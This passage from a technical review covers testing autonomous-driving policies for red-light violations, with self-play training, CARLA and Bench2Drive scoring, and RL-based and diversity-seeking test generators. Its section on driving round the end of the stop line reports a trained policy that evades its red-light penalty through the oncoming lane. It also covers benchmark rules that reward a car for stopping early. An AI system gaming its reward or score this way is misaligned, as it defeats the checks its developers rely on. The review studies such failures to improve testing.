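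Neither method would catch the network that mistakes red for green when the sun is low. Li and colleagues passed the state of the traffic lights from the simulator to Apollo and Autoware, so no camera had to recognise them. In a metamorphic test, the policy would stop at noon and fail to stop in the evening. The test would not report this as a fault, because its relation allows a policy to pass the easy case and fail the hard one.

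DynNPC can vary the time of day, but the good behaviour of other vehicles doesn't show whether the ego vehicle could have recognised the light. To judge that, the tester would need a standard for perception comparable to the limit on braking. The tester could, for example, show people the same camera frames and ask them the colour of the light. If they can tell it is red while the car still has room to stop, the violation was avoidable.

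## A self-play driving policy that runs red lights

A policy can run red lights even if it never has to recognise one in a camera image. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies that received the colour of every light directly from the simulator. In tests, red-light violations were one policy's most common infraction. The researchers watched 110 of these violations and concluded that most came from differing definitions of running a red light, and the rest from a loophole in the reward.

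### Training among copies of itself

In self-play, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself, without recordings of human drivers. Each training episode places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a 200-by-200-metre area of Tartu, the Estonian city where the researchers hope to use the policy in a real car. An episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds, and the policy picks a steering angle and an acceleration for each moving vehicle ten times a second.

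In half of the episodes, all traffic lights are off. In the rest, each light starts in a random state and stays in each state for a random time between 0.5 and 10 seconds, so a yellow light may last only half a second. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and is between about 7 and 24 metres from the line when such a yellow begins, it is in a dilemma zone. It can't reach the line before the light turns red at that speed, and it can't stop in time even with the hardest braking available to the policy, 4 m/s², so some of the penalties in training were bad luck.

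The reward has eight terms. These four matter most at a traffic light:

| Event | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| The car reaches a waypoint on its route | +0.25 |
| The car touches a stop line while the light is red | −C_red |
| The car hits another vehicle at v metres per second | −C_collision × (1 + 0.1v) |
| The car faces the wrong way along a lane | about −C_align per time step |

The simulator draws the coefficients at random for each vehicle and shows them to the policy. C_red lies between 0 and 1, so some vehicles receive almost no penalty for running a red light. The variation is meant to fill the training traffic with drivers of different habits. For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set every coefficient to its maximum, which is 1 for C_red and 0.025 for C_align.

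In the earlier invented example, a penalty deterred the car only if it outweighed the time saved by running the light. A penalty of 1 is large enough. Waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, so waiting through a ten-second red light delays two of them, worth 0.5 in total, which is half the penalty for driving straight over the line.

### Infractions in CARLA

Sisask and colleagues tested the two policies in the CARLA simulator on three sets of routes, running each route three times. One policy was a Transformer, a network that relates every observed object to every other. The other used the simpler Deep Sets design, which condenses each group of objects into a summary. They compared the results with those published for Gigaflow, a self-play system trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges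 from Self-Play*).

| Routes | Policy | Route completed (%) | Red lights run | Stop signs run | Collisions with vehicles | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Deep Sets | 56 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 30 |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Transformer | 84 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 29 |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Gigaflow | 97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 93 |
| LAV | Deep Sets | 52 | 1.12 | 1.91 | 0.10 | 27 |
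| LAV | Transformer | 80 | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 | 17 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99 |
| Longest6 | Deep Sets | 36 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 18 |
| Longest6 | Transformer | 67 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 23 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 99 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 92 |

The paper doesn't state whether the infraction counts are per route or per kilometre, so they are more reliable for comparing policies than for estimating how often a car runs a red light. If they are per route, the Deep Sets policy may look better on Longest6 than it really was, because it completed only 36% of the distance and probably reached fewer lights.

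On the Leaderboard routes, the Transformer ran about a hundred red lights for every collision with another vehicle, so a collision check would have missed nearly all of its faults.

### Two definitions of running a red light

Sisask and colleagues estimate that around 84% of the 110 violations, or about 92, happened when the light changed from green through yellow to red after the car had crossed the stop line. In training, a car lost reward only if its outline touched the line while the light was red. Under CARLA's rule, as the researchers describe it, a car commits a violation if it isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red, even if it is past the line.

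The table below applies both definitions to a hypothetical 4.5-metre-long car that doesn't stop. The junction begins 6 metres beyond the stop line. The last column uses the rule in Prince George's County's *What is running a red light?*, a guide for drivers in Maryland. Under that rule, a driver who enters the junction after the light has turned red is a violator, but a driver who is already in the junction by then, perhaps waiting to turn left, is not.

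| Position when the light turns red | Training reward | CARLA | Prince George's County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front bumper 1 m before the line | violation | violation | violation |
| Front bumper 1 m past the line, rear still behind it | violation | violation | violation |
| Whole car past the line, front bumper 1 m before the junction | no violation | violation | violation |
| Front of the car in the junction, rear outside | no violation | violation | unclear |
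| Whole car in the junction | no violation | no violation | no violation |

The third and fourth rows correspond to the 84%. CARLA's rule is strict, but it agrees with the county's in the third row, so these violations are more than a mismatch. The policy did what it was rewarded for, but a red-light camera would still have caught it in at least some places.

At 10 metres per second, the invented car takes 0.45 seconds to clear the line after its front bumper reaches it, and 1.05 seconds to get fully into the junction. The two definitions therefore disagree only about cars that reach the line between 0.45 and 1.05 seconds before the light turns red. Few cars would reach the line in that window by chance. The reward may account for some of them, because it has no penalty for crossing on yellow and so encourages the policy to cross just before red. The window would also be longer for slower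 cars, which take more time to get from the line into the junction.

Sisask and colleagues present the mismatch as a hypothesis. Rescoring the same recordings under the training definition would test it, since the violations caused by the mismatch should disappear.

Measurements of human driving also depend on how running a red light is defined. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) counts a vehicle as running the light if it crosses the stop line on red. The measured rate falls if the light must already have been red for some time, such as three seconds.

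### Driving round the end of the stop line

In the other 16% of the violations, about 18 of the 110, the policy exploited a gap in its reward. The simulator represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car could get past a red light without touching it:

1. The car approaches a red light in its own lane.
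2. Before the line, it moves into the oncoming lane.
3. It passes the end of the line without touching it, so it receives no red-light penalty.
4. It enters the junction on red and continues to its next waypoint.

The published coefficients show why this can pay. A car facing the wrong way along a lane loses about 0.025 per time step, or 0.25 per second. At the settings used in the tests, the approximate costs at a light that stays red for ten seconds are as follows:

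| What the car does | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Waits for green | 0.5 |
| Drives over the red line | 1 |
| Spends one second in the oncoming lane | 0.25 |

These figures leave out the smaller reward terms and the risk of a crash. They also hold only if the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the oncoming lane. If it uses the car's own lane instead, the detour incurs almost no penalty. Either way, raising the red-light penalty wouldn't help, because the car never incurs it.

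In self-play, the oncoming drivers are copies of the same policy, and most of them also have an incentive to avoid a crash, so the risk of a head-on collision may do less to deter a policy from using the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In CARLA, three of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened in the oncoming lane while it was overtaking.

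An oracle based on the same line would also miss this car, and so would the flag described earlier, because the car never crosses the stop line. The flag should instead store the colour of the light when the car enters the junction, whichever lane it uses.

Sisask and colleagues propose adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would close the gap, but a penalty that applied throughout the junction would also punish a car that entered on green and got stuck behind a queue. Penalizing only entry on red would avoid that. They have not reported retraining with either version, and their hand-built tests on the map of Tartu cover turns, stop lines and pedestrian crossings but not traffic lights.

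The policies' stop-sign violations had a simpler cause, which was that the reward didn't penalise driving past a stop sign. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers treated the line at either kind of sign as a yield line. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, which counts them all equally. In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

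Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, found a similar problem with SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model. When they partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, the share of scenarios with a stop-sign infraction rose from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but it stopped too far from the line for CARLA to count the stop.

### Why Gigaflow ran so few red lights

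Gigaflow's results make the explanation for the 84% less certain. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled and penalised red lights in much the same way as they did, yet it ran almost no red lights. If the difference between the two definitions could produce two or three violations on its own, Gigaflow should have had them too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 16% of Gigaflow's infractions in CARLA to the simulator's "fuzzy stop sign and red light checks", but Gigaflow had few infractions of any kind.

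The training maps may matter, because Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps and its policy had therefore driven through junctions like those in the test, while the Tartu policies had not. A different distance between the stop line and the junction could change how often a car gets caught between them.

Gigaflow also trained a network of about six million parameters on 9,500 years of simulated driving, while the Transformer has 638,000 parameters and trained on 57 years. Sisask and colleagues name scale and explicit rewards for traffic rules as two ways to close the gap. Scale is less promising for the loophole, since a policy that gets better at collecting reward may also get better at exploiting it.

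*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Policies trained for up to 100 billion steps still had more at-fault collisions among vehicles that followed a different driving model than among copies of themselves. The paper attributes Gigaflow's wider generalisation to its randomised reward coefficients, but the Tartu policies had those too. Sisask and colleagues confirmed that the coefficients for collisions, lane position and leaving the road changed how the cars drove, but they report no such check for the red-light coefficient.

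Gigaflow's best-known figure is more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. According to Sisask and colleagues, those incidents are collisions and departures from the road, so the figure doesn't measure red-light behaviour.

### How benchmarks score a red light

CARLA's standard driving score for a route is the percentage of it completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. The final score is the average over all routes.

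Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark that runs in CARLA, keeps the factor of 0.70 for red lights. Each of its 220 routes is built around one difficult scenario. It also reports a success rate, the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in time without an infraction.

| Route | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without infractions | 100 | yes |
| Completed with one red light run | 70 | no |
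| Completed with two red lights run | 49 | no |
| Completed with one collision with a vehicle | 60 | no |
| 70% completed without infractions | 70 | no |

A car that runs a red light therefore gets the same score as one that gets stuck after 70% of the route. *SafeDrive* (2026) also lists a factor of 0.70 for a car that takes more than four minutes over a scenario, so waiting too long lowers the score as much as running the light.

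Averaging scores across routes hides more detail. A model that runs one red light on every tenth route and otherwise drives perfectly has a driving score of 97. Its success rate of 90% is more informative, but doesn't show what went wrong on the other routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects the published scores of 15 models. SparseDriveV2 has the highest driving score, 89.15, and a success rate of 70%. If its successful routes scored 100, the failed ones averaged about 64, which almost any mix of collisions, red lights and unfinished routes could produce.

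A model can get a mediocre score without responding to traffic lights. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a program that ignores all sensor data and steers towards the next point on the route at a constant 5 metres per second, so it can't stop for anything. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive it scored 48.57, close to the scores of two widely cited models, UniAD (53.42) and VAD (52.37).

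How slow driving is scored can also change the result more than running many red lights does. Wang and colleagues cite the model Hydra-NeXt, which scores 65.89 when slow driving reduces the driving score and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's usual rules, which measure speed separately and allow more time. That 8-point difference is as large as the loss from running one red light on 27% of otherwise perfect routes.

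Multiplying the factors can even reward a car for giving up. CARLA Leaderboard reports that participants had an incentive to stop early, because moving on risked a larger loss than standing still. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* therefore replaces the product with

penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

where the coefficient for a red light is 0.40. Suppose a car has run three red lights in the first 80% of a route and will run a fourth if it continues. With the old factors, it scores 27 if it stops and 24 if it finishes. With the new formula, it scores 36 if it stops and 38 if it finishes. But a car with no infractions that is about to run its first light still does better by stopping, with 80 points against 71.

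Some researchers add their own measures, which can also hide red-light violations. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports a "dynamic infraction rate", the total number of collisions with other road users, red-light violations and stop-sign violations per route. A model could halve its collisions and double its red-light violations without changing this rate.

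### Red-light rates of end-to-end models

An end-to-end model uses one network to turn sensor data, such as camera images, into a planned path. Few papers on these models report red-light violations separately. *TrajWAM* (2026) does so for part of its Bench2Drive results. The model reached the destination on 190 of 220 routes, but 24 of those runs failed because of an infraction. The car left the planned route in nine of the 24, collided with a vehicle in eight, and ran a red light in only one.

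One violation in 190 routes is a rate of about 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 2.9%. The count also leaves out any red lights on the 30 routes that ended early. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive routes are only about 150 metres long and that models have already seen the test towns in training. Many routes may not include a red light. Dividing the violations by the number of red lights the car encountered would give a more useful rate.

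The *RedLight-VLA* rates described earlier use red lights as the denominator, but they are for planned paths. Extra training lowered them only slightly, while the red-light reward term in *DriveZero* roughly halved the violation rate. These percentages can't be compared with each other because each has a different denominator.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained existing models to detect traffic lights and signs as an additional task. They tested the models on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that checks planned paths of four seconds and includes a score for obeying traffic lights. In the harder stage of the test, which starts from altered positions, compliance with traffic lights rose from 98.0% to 98.9% for LTF and from 98.6% to 99.3% for DrivoR, roughly halving their violations. For DiffusionDrive, it fell from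 98.2% to 98.1%. These figures exclude violations that the human driver in the original recording also committed.

On Bench2Drive, the same approach, combined with information about how lanes connect, raised VAD's driving score from 42.3 to 56.4 and its success rate from 15% to 21.3%. VAD also drove more slowly relative to the surrounding traffic, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as correcting overly aggressive driving. They don't report how many red lights VAD ran before and after, so the improvement could have come from fewer collisions.

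In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of LTF to locate lights and signs without learning the lights' colours or the signs' types. Its overall NAVSIM-v2 score rose from 25.1 to 26.2, compared with 28.9 for the version that also learned colours and types.

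## Whether guided search beats random testing

A guided method has to find enough extra faults to justify the work of building it. STARLA found 11% to 32% more faulty episodes than random testing, and LawBreaker hit 3% to 25% more of its targets. The researchers who built each method also ran its comparison. When a second research group repeated the experiment for a third method, MORLOT, they did not find the advantage over random testing that was first reported.

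### A tester that learns while the car drives

LawBreaker sets up a scenario before the simulation starts, so it can't react to what the ego vehicle does. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presented MORLOT, which changes the scenario while the car is driving. It adds a second agent to the simulator, a tester that controls part of the surroundings and uses reinforcement learning to learn how to make the ego vehicle's driving model fail. The driving model itself no longer learns.

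The tester's state consists of 19 numbers that describe the movement of the ego vehicle, the vehicle in front and one pedestrian, as well as the rain, the fog and the height of the sun. At each time step, the tester picks one of 17 actions. Four of them slightly change the throttle or steering of the vehicle in front. Others change the pedestrian's speed or direction, or the weather and light, and one does nothing. Neither the state nor the actions include the traffic lights, so the tester can't observe or change their colour.

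Traffic lights do appear among the six requirements that MORLOT tries to make the car break:

1. The car stays in its lane.
2. It doesn't hit another vehicle.
3. It doesn't hit a pedestrian.
4. It doesn't hit a fixed object, such as a signpost.
5. It reaches its destination in time.
6. It obeys traffic lights.

For each of the first five violations, the tester's reward is 1/d, where d measures how far the car is from the violation. The reward jumps to 1,000,000 when the violation happens. Ul Haq and colleagues had no such distance for traffic lights, which they attribute to a limitation of the CARLA simulator, so the sixth reward is zero until the car runs a red light.

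MORLOT learns with Q-learning, which stores its Q-values in a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The study uses α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so each update moves the entry 1% of the way towards the new estimate. The tester can use what it has learned about a state only if it encounters that state again.

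MORLOT keeps a separate table for each requirement. It chooses some actions at random. For the rest, it uses the table for the unbroken requirement that had the highest reward in the previous step. If the vehicle in front is 10 metres away and the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the rewards are 1/10 and 1/20, so MORLOT picks an action that should cause a collision with the vehicle.

This rule leaves the traffic-light table unused. Before the car runs a light, the reward for that requirement is zero, so another requirement ranks higher. Once the car has run a light, MORLOT takes the requirement off the list. MORLOT could use the table only if the car had already broken the other five requirements, which never happened in the experiments because the car never hit a fixed object. Any red-light violation that MORLOT found therefore came from random actions or from actions chosen to break another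 requirement.

### The original comparison

Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, a neural network that combines camera images with laser scans to drive. It was then the highest-ranked publicly available model on CARLA's leaderboard. They used three routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. On each route, they ran each method ten times, for four hours per run. The table shows in how many of the ten runs each method got TransFuser to break a requirement at least once.

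| Requirement broken | Straight: random / MORLOT | Left turn: random / MORLOT | Right turn: random / MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1 / 5 | 8 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 2 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 7 / 10 | 3 / 8 | 6 / 9 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Destination not reached in time | 8 / 5 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 6 |
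| Traffic lights | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 |

On average, a MORLOT run revealed violations of 3.1 requirements on the straight road, 2.9 on the left turn and 2.4 on the right turn, compared with 1.6, 1.7 and 0.9 for random testing. The differences were statistically significant on all three routes. In the same study, MOSA, the algorithm that STARLA uses to select episodes, and its variant FITEST did no better than random testing. Both had to choose a sequence of up to 2,500 changes before each simulation and received a score only at the end. Ul Haq and colleagues give this as the main reason for MORLOT's lead.

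It is suspicious that random testing never recorded a collision with another vehicle or a red-light violation in 30 runs totaling 120 hours, while MORLOT caused vehicle collisions in every run on two of the routes. MOSA and FITEST also recorded neither fault.

### Repeating the experiment

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, traced these zeros to a setting in the published code. CARLA's sensors write every violation to a file. MORLOT reads the file after each step and the code then deletes it, whereas random testing reads it only at the end of an episode. A setting called "RL" must be off for random testing, but it was on by default and the instructions didn't originally mention it. With it on, random testing doesn't get the sensor record and has to detect collisions from the distances between objects. The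 code measures these distances from the objects' centres, so two cars can touch while the distance is still above zero.

Red-light violations were affected even more, because they cannot be inferred from a distance measurement. With the default setting, random testing could apparently make a car run a red light without ever recording the violation.

Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of random testing 20 times on each route, again for four hours at a time. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

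| Violations counted | MORLOT | Random, correct setting | Random, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| All, left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| All, right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |
| Red lights only, right turn | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.00 |

With the correct setting, random testing matched MORLOT, and the small differences in the number of requirements broken could easily be due to chance. With the default setting, random testing performed about as badly as in the original study, which suggests that the original comparison also used the default.

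On the right turn, MORLOT found 25 red-light violations in 20 runs, and random testing found 24 in the same number of runs. On each of the other two routes, MORLOT found one and random testing found none. At about five minutes per simulation, the figure Ul Haq and colleagues report, a four-hour run contained about 48 simulations. Random testing therefore found roughly one red-light violation per 40 simulations on the right turn, which is frequent enough to find without guidance.

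Giamattei and colleagues did not repeat the tests of MOSA and FITEST. Both methods check the results only at the end of an episode, as random testing does, so their poor scores may have the same cause. The original study is therefore weak evidence against them too.

### Why the tester learned so little

The correct setting explains why random testing improved, but not why MORLOT does no better than random testing after learning for four hours. Giamattei and colleagues counted the rows in MORLOT's tables and found that they grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. MORLOT was nearly always in a new state, for which it had no stored experience to use.

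This is unsurprising given the size of the state space. According to the original paper, rain and fog each have 41 possible levels and the sun has 61 positions, which gives 41 × 41 × 61 = 102,541 combinations before counting any vehicles. A run of 48 simulations with at most 2,500 steps each has no more than 120,000 steps. The paper also describes rounding positions and speeds to reduce the number of states, but Giamattei and colleagues report that the code joins the unrounded values of all 19 variables into one label, so two nearly identical situations get separate rows.

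Two of the rewards also caused problems. The reward for not reaching the destination is highest at the start of the route and falls as the car advances, almost regardless of what the tester does, so it doesn't show which actions help. The reward for hitting a fixed object is usually high because objects stand near the road, but the car rarely hits one. After MORLOT had caused the easier violations, the fixed-object reward was often the highest, and the tester spent the rest of its time trying to cause such a collision without success.

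### A redesigned tester

Giamattei and colleagues then built a tester that pursues one requirement at a time. They replaced the table with a deep Q-network, the type of network that the agents in the STARLA experiments used. Unlike a table, a network can apply what it learned in one state to similar states. They kept the 17 actions and the rewards for each requirement. For comparison, they ran the old table-based learner on collisions with the vehicle in front. It did no better than random testing even with this single goal.

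On the straight road and the right turn, the new tester caused about twice as many collisions with the vehicle in front as random testing did. On the straight road, its first collision also came an hour earlier on average. On the left turn, it did worse than random testing. Later experiments covered lane keeping and pedestrians, again with 20 runs per method and route.

| Violation | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
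|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with the vehicle in front | significantly more | significantly fewer | significantly more |
| Leaving the lane | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Collision with a pedestrian | significantly fewer | no significant difference | significantly fewer |

The redesigned tester beat random testing in two of nine comparisons and lost in three. These results are less favourable than the paper's abstract, which reports that the tester "outperforms random search". Giamattei and colleagues argue that learning helps where violations are hard to find by chance. The vehicle collisions fit this explanation, since random testing averaged about one per run on the straight road, fewer than one on the right turn and eleven on the left turn. There is too little evidence on lane keeping to support it. On the straight road, the redesigned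 tester made the car leave its lane in 3 of 20 runs and random testing did so in 1.

On the left turn, the reward misled the tester. The tester received a small reward at every step for keeping the vehicle in front close to the ego vehicle and a large one for a collision. It learned to steer the vehicle in front close to the ego vehicle, but on this route that seldom led to a crash. Random testing was effective because it left the vehicle in front driving nearly straight. Only four of its 17 actions affect that vehicle, and their small effects tend to cancel out. At the bend, the vehicle hit an obstacle and stopped partly in the ego vehicle's lane, and TransFuser drove into it.

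Giamattei and colleagues suggest rewarding the probability of a collision instead of closeness, describing positions relative to the ego vehicle, and giving the tester larger actions such as "change lane". They did not test these changes or run the new tester on traffic lights. A red-light tester would need a reward that rises before the violation, which the robustness scores from LawBreaker could provide. Its state would also need to include the colour of the light, and it would preferably have some control over the signal timing.

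### Several vehicles working together

*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train several vehicles, three by default, to work together to surround the ego vehicle. Training takes about 15 minutes because it uses a simplified world without roads. In the full simulation, rules convert the learned movements into ordinary manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lanes.

When a vehicle gets into a suitable position, a second set of rules takes over and makes it follow a pattern based on studies of real crashes. For example, a vehicle diagonally in front of the ego vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane and then slows down, brakes or changes lane again.

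Liang and Zheng tested the method in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, on four-lane roads. The driving system under test followed handwritten rules for keeping its distance. Each method had 200 simulations per road type, and the table gives the percentage that ended in a safety violation, averaged over five repetitions.

| Road type | MARL-OT | Vehicles that learn separately | Genetic algorithm | Random |
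|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.1 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Roundabout | 10.3 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Merge | 11.1 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| T-junction | 11.1 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Circular road | 14.9 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Crossroads | 9.3 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Mixed | 13.0 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The headline improvement of 136.2% is a rise from 4.7% to 11.1% at the T-junction. Where lanes merge, coordination made almost no difference. The genetic algorithm found fewer violations than random testing on three of the seven road types. This is probably because its fitness function rewarded only actual violations, so the search had no guidance until one happened by chance.

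MARL-OT's lead over random testing is large, but coordination may not be the main cause. Liang and Zheng describe the random baseline as choosing among the basic manoeuvres, without the crash patterns available to MARL-OT. A random baseline that triggered the same patterns at random moments would show how much the learning contributes.

The method also lets other vehicles drive very aggressively. Its patterns start when a vehicle is within 3.5 metres of the ego vehicle, whereas DynNPC lets a vehicle slow down in front of the ego vehicle only when it is at least 30 metres away. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s and brake equally hard, the ego vehicle has to react within 0.35 seconds to avoid a collision. Some of the violations may therefore have been unavoidable. Five experienced testers rated a sample for realism and gave median scores above 4 out of 5, but these ratings don't establish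 which driver was at fault.

Liang and Zheng count only crashes and dangerous manoeuvres that involve at least two nearby vehicles, so their results don't cover red lights.

### More faulty episodes, fewer kinds of fault

Giamattei and colleagues plotted the path of the vehicle in front before each collision. On the straight road and the right turn, their new tester had learned to drive that vehicle into roadside obstacles so that its tail stuck out into the lane. TransFuser then failed to avoid it. The tester may therefore have caused twice as many collisions by finding the same weakness twice as often.

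In this hypothetical example, two methods each run 1,000 episodes using a policy with four defects, all of which make it run red lights.

| Cause of the red-light violation | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up on yellow and arrives too late | 118 | 41 |
| Mistakes red for green in low sun | 2 | 12 |
| Drives on when a lorry hides the light | 0 | 5 |
| Turns right on red without stopping where it must | 0 | 2 |
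| Faulty episodes | 120 | 60 |
| Kinds of fault | 2 | 4 |

Method A finds twice as many faulty episodes as method B but half as many kinds of fault. Engineers who fix every cause they have seen will remove two defects after using method A and four after using method B. Counting broken requirements, as in the MORLOT study, would give both methods a score of one because every episode breaks the same rule.

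A tool can record what the car did and under what conditions, but not the causes in the left-hand column, so it needs some measurable substitute for the kind of fault.

### Searching for different behaviour

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes each test by how the policy behaves in it. For Lunar Lander, a benchmark in which a policy lands a spacecraft, the paper uses the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. These two measurements form a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and each test belongs in one cell.

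They adapted two existing search methods to this idea. MAP-Elites keeps one test per cell and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs a batch of random tests and places each in its cell.
2. It picks stored tests and changes their starting conditions slightly.
3. It runs the new tests and finds their cells.
4. If a cell is empty, it stores the new test there. If the cell is occupied, it keeps the test in which the policy earned the lower reward.
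5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the testing budget runs out.

The other method, Novelty Search, ignores the reward and favours tests whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier ones.

A grid reduces one danger of using reward as a guide. In the earlier invented example, a search for low rewards would have selected the careful car over the one that ran the red light. If speed at the stop line were one of the grid's measurements, the two cars would be in different cells and MAP-Elites would keep both.

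Mazouni and colleagues compared the two methods with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an existing tool that looks for unfamiliar sequences of states. Besides Lunar Lander, they used Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground, and Taxi, where a policy collects and delivers passengers on a grid. They ran 5,000 tests with each method, with ten repetitions. The percentages below are relative to random testing, and the last column counts the cells with at least one fault.

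| Task | Method | Faults found | Cells with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | MAP-Elites | +30% | no clear difference |
| Bipedal Walker | Novelty Search | +56% | no clear difference |
| Bipedal Walker | MDPFuzz | +17% | no clear difference |
| Lunar Lander | MAP-Elites | up to +206% | +189% |
| Lunar Lander | Novelty Search | up to +152% | +138% |
| Lunar Lander | MDPFuzz | about the same | no clear difference |
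| Taxi | MAP-Elites | +12% | no clear difference |
| Taxi | Novelty Search | −23% | no clear difference |
| Taxi | MDPFuzz | −27% | no clear difference |

On Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found 56% more faults than random testing, but not clearly more kinds of fault. On Lunar Lander, Novelty Search and MAP-Elites both found more faults and more kinds of fault than random testing. MAP-Elites was the only method that found more faults than random testing on all three tasks, which makes it the safer choice. Results with Novelty Search varied widely between repetitions.

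Mazouni and colleagues also measured diversity by how far apart the final states of the failed runs were, which changed the ranking. On Lunar Lander, the new methods' failures were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing. They attribute this to the craft first touching down in many different places but then sliding into the same edge of the landscape. On Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest faults, but their final states were up to 50% further apart than those from random testing.

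The choice of measurements also affects how many faults a search finds. With four pairs of measurements on Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found from about 20% fewer faults than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites found at least 11.5% more faults than random testing with every pair.

A tester looking for red-light violations might measure the car's speed at the stop line and the time since the light turned red. These measurements would separate the car that speeds up on yellow from the other cases in the constructed example. But a car that mistakes red for green in low sun and a car that can't see the light behind a lorry may both cross at full speed, long after the change. They would then share a cell, and MAP-Elites would keep only one. To tell them apart, the tester would also have to measure the sun's height or the light's visibility.

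The experiments fixed all random effects, so repeating a test produced the same run. In real traffic, the same starting conditions could lead to a different cell each time.

### Measuring novelty by prediction error

Choosing measurements by hand requires knowledge of the task, and a poor choice can hide faults. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which avoids this step by estimating how unfamiliar a scenario is from the states the policy passes through.

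CureFuzz uses two small neural networks with the same structure. One, the target, has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output. For a state s, the novelty score is the squared difference between their outputs:

E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

The target's output has no meaning of its own, but the predictor gets better at reproducing it for the kinds of state it has already seen. After hundreds of approaches to a red light at noon, the error for such states is small, while the first approach in low sun should produce a larger one. A scenario's score is its average error over all its states. CureFuzz then more often alters scenarios that have a high score or seem likely to cause a crash.

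He et al. tested CureFuzz on tasks that included driving, aircraft collision avoidance and video games. They report that it found substantially more faults, and more distinct types of fault, than the best earlier method. When they used the crash scenarios to repair the policies and ran CureFuzz again, it found 73% fewer faults, which shows that the scenarios were useful for retraining. A different test method would better show whether the repaired policies had become safer in general, because a second search with the same tool may miss the same faults as the first.

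Like Zolfagharian and colleagues, He and colleagues don't count a low reward as a failure if nothing catastrophic happened. Their tool, CureFuzz, would therefore ignore every red light the car ran on an empty road unless the tester defined running a red light as a crash.

An unfamiliar state can be unimportant. If the policy receives camera images, a new billboard can raise the prediction error as much as a hidden traffic light. Hand-picked measurements have the opposite weakness, since they register only the differences the tester thought of.

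### Using the tests again

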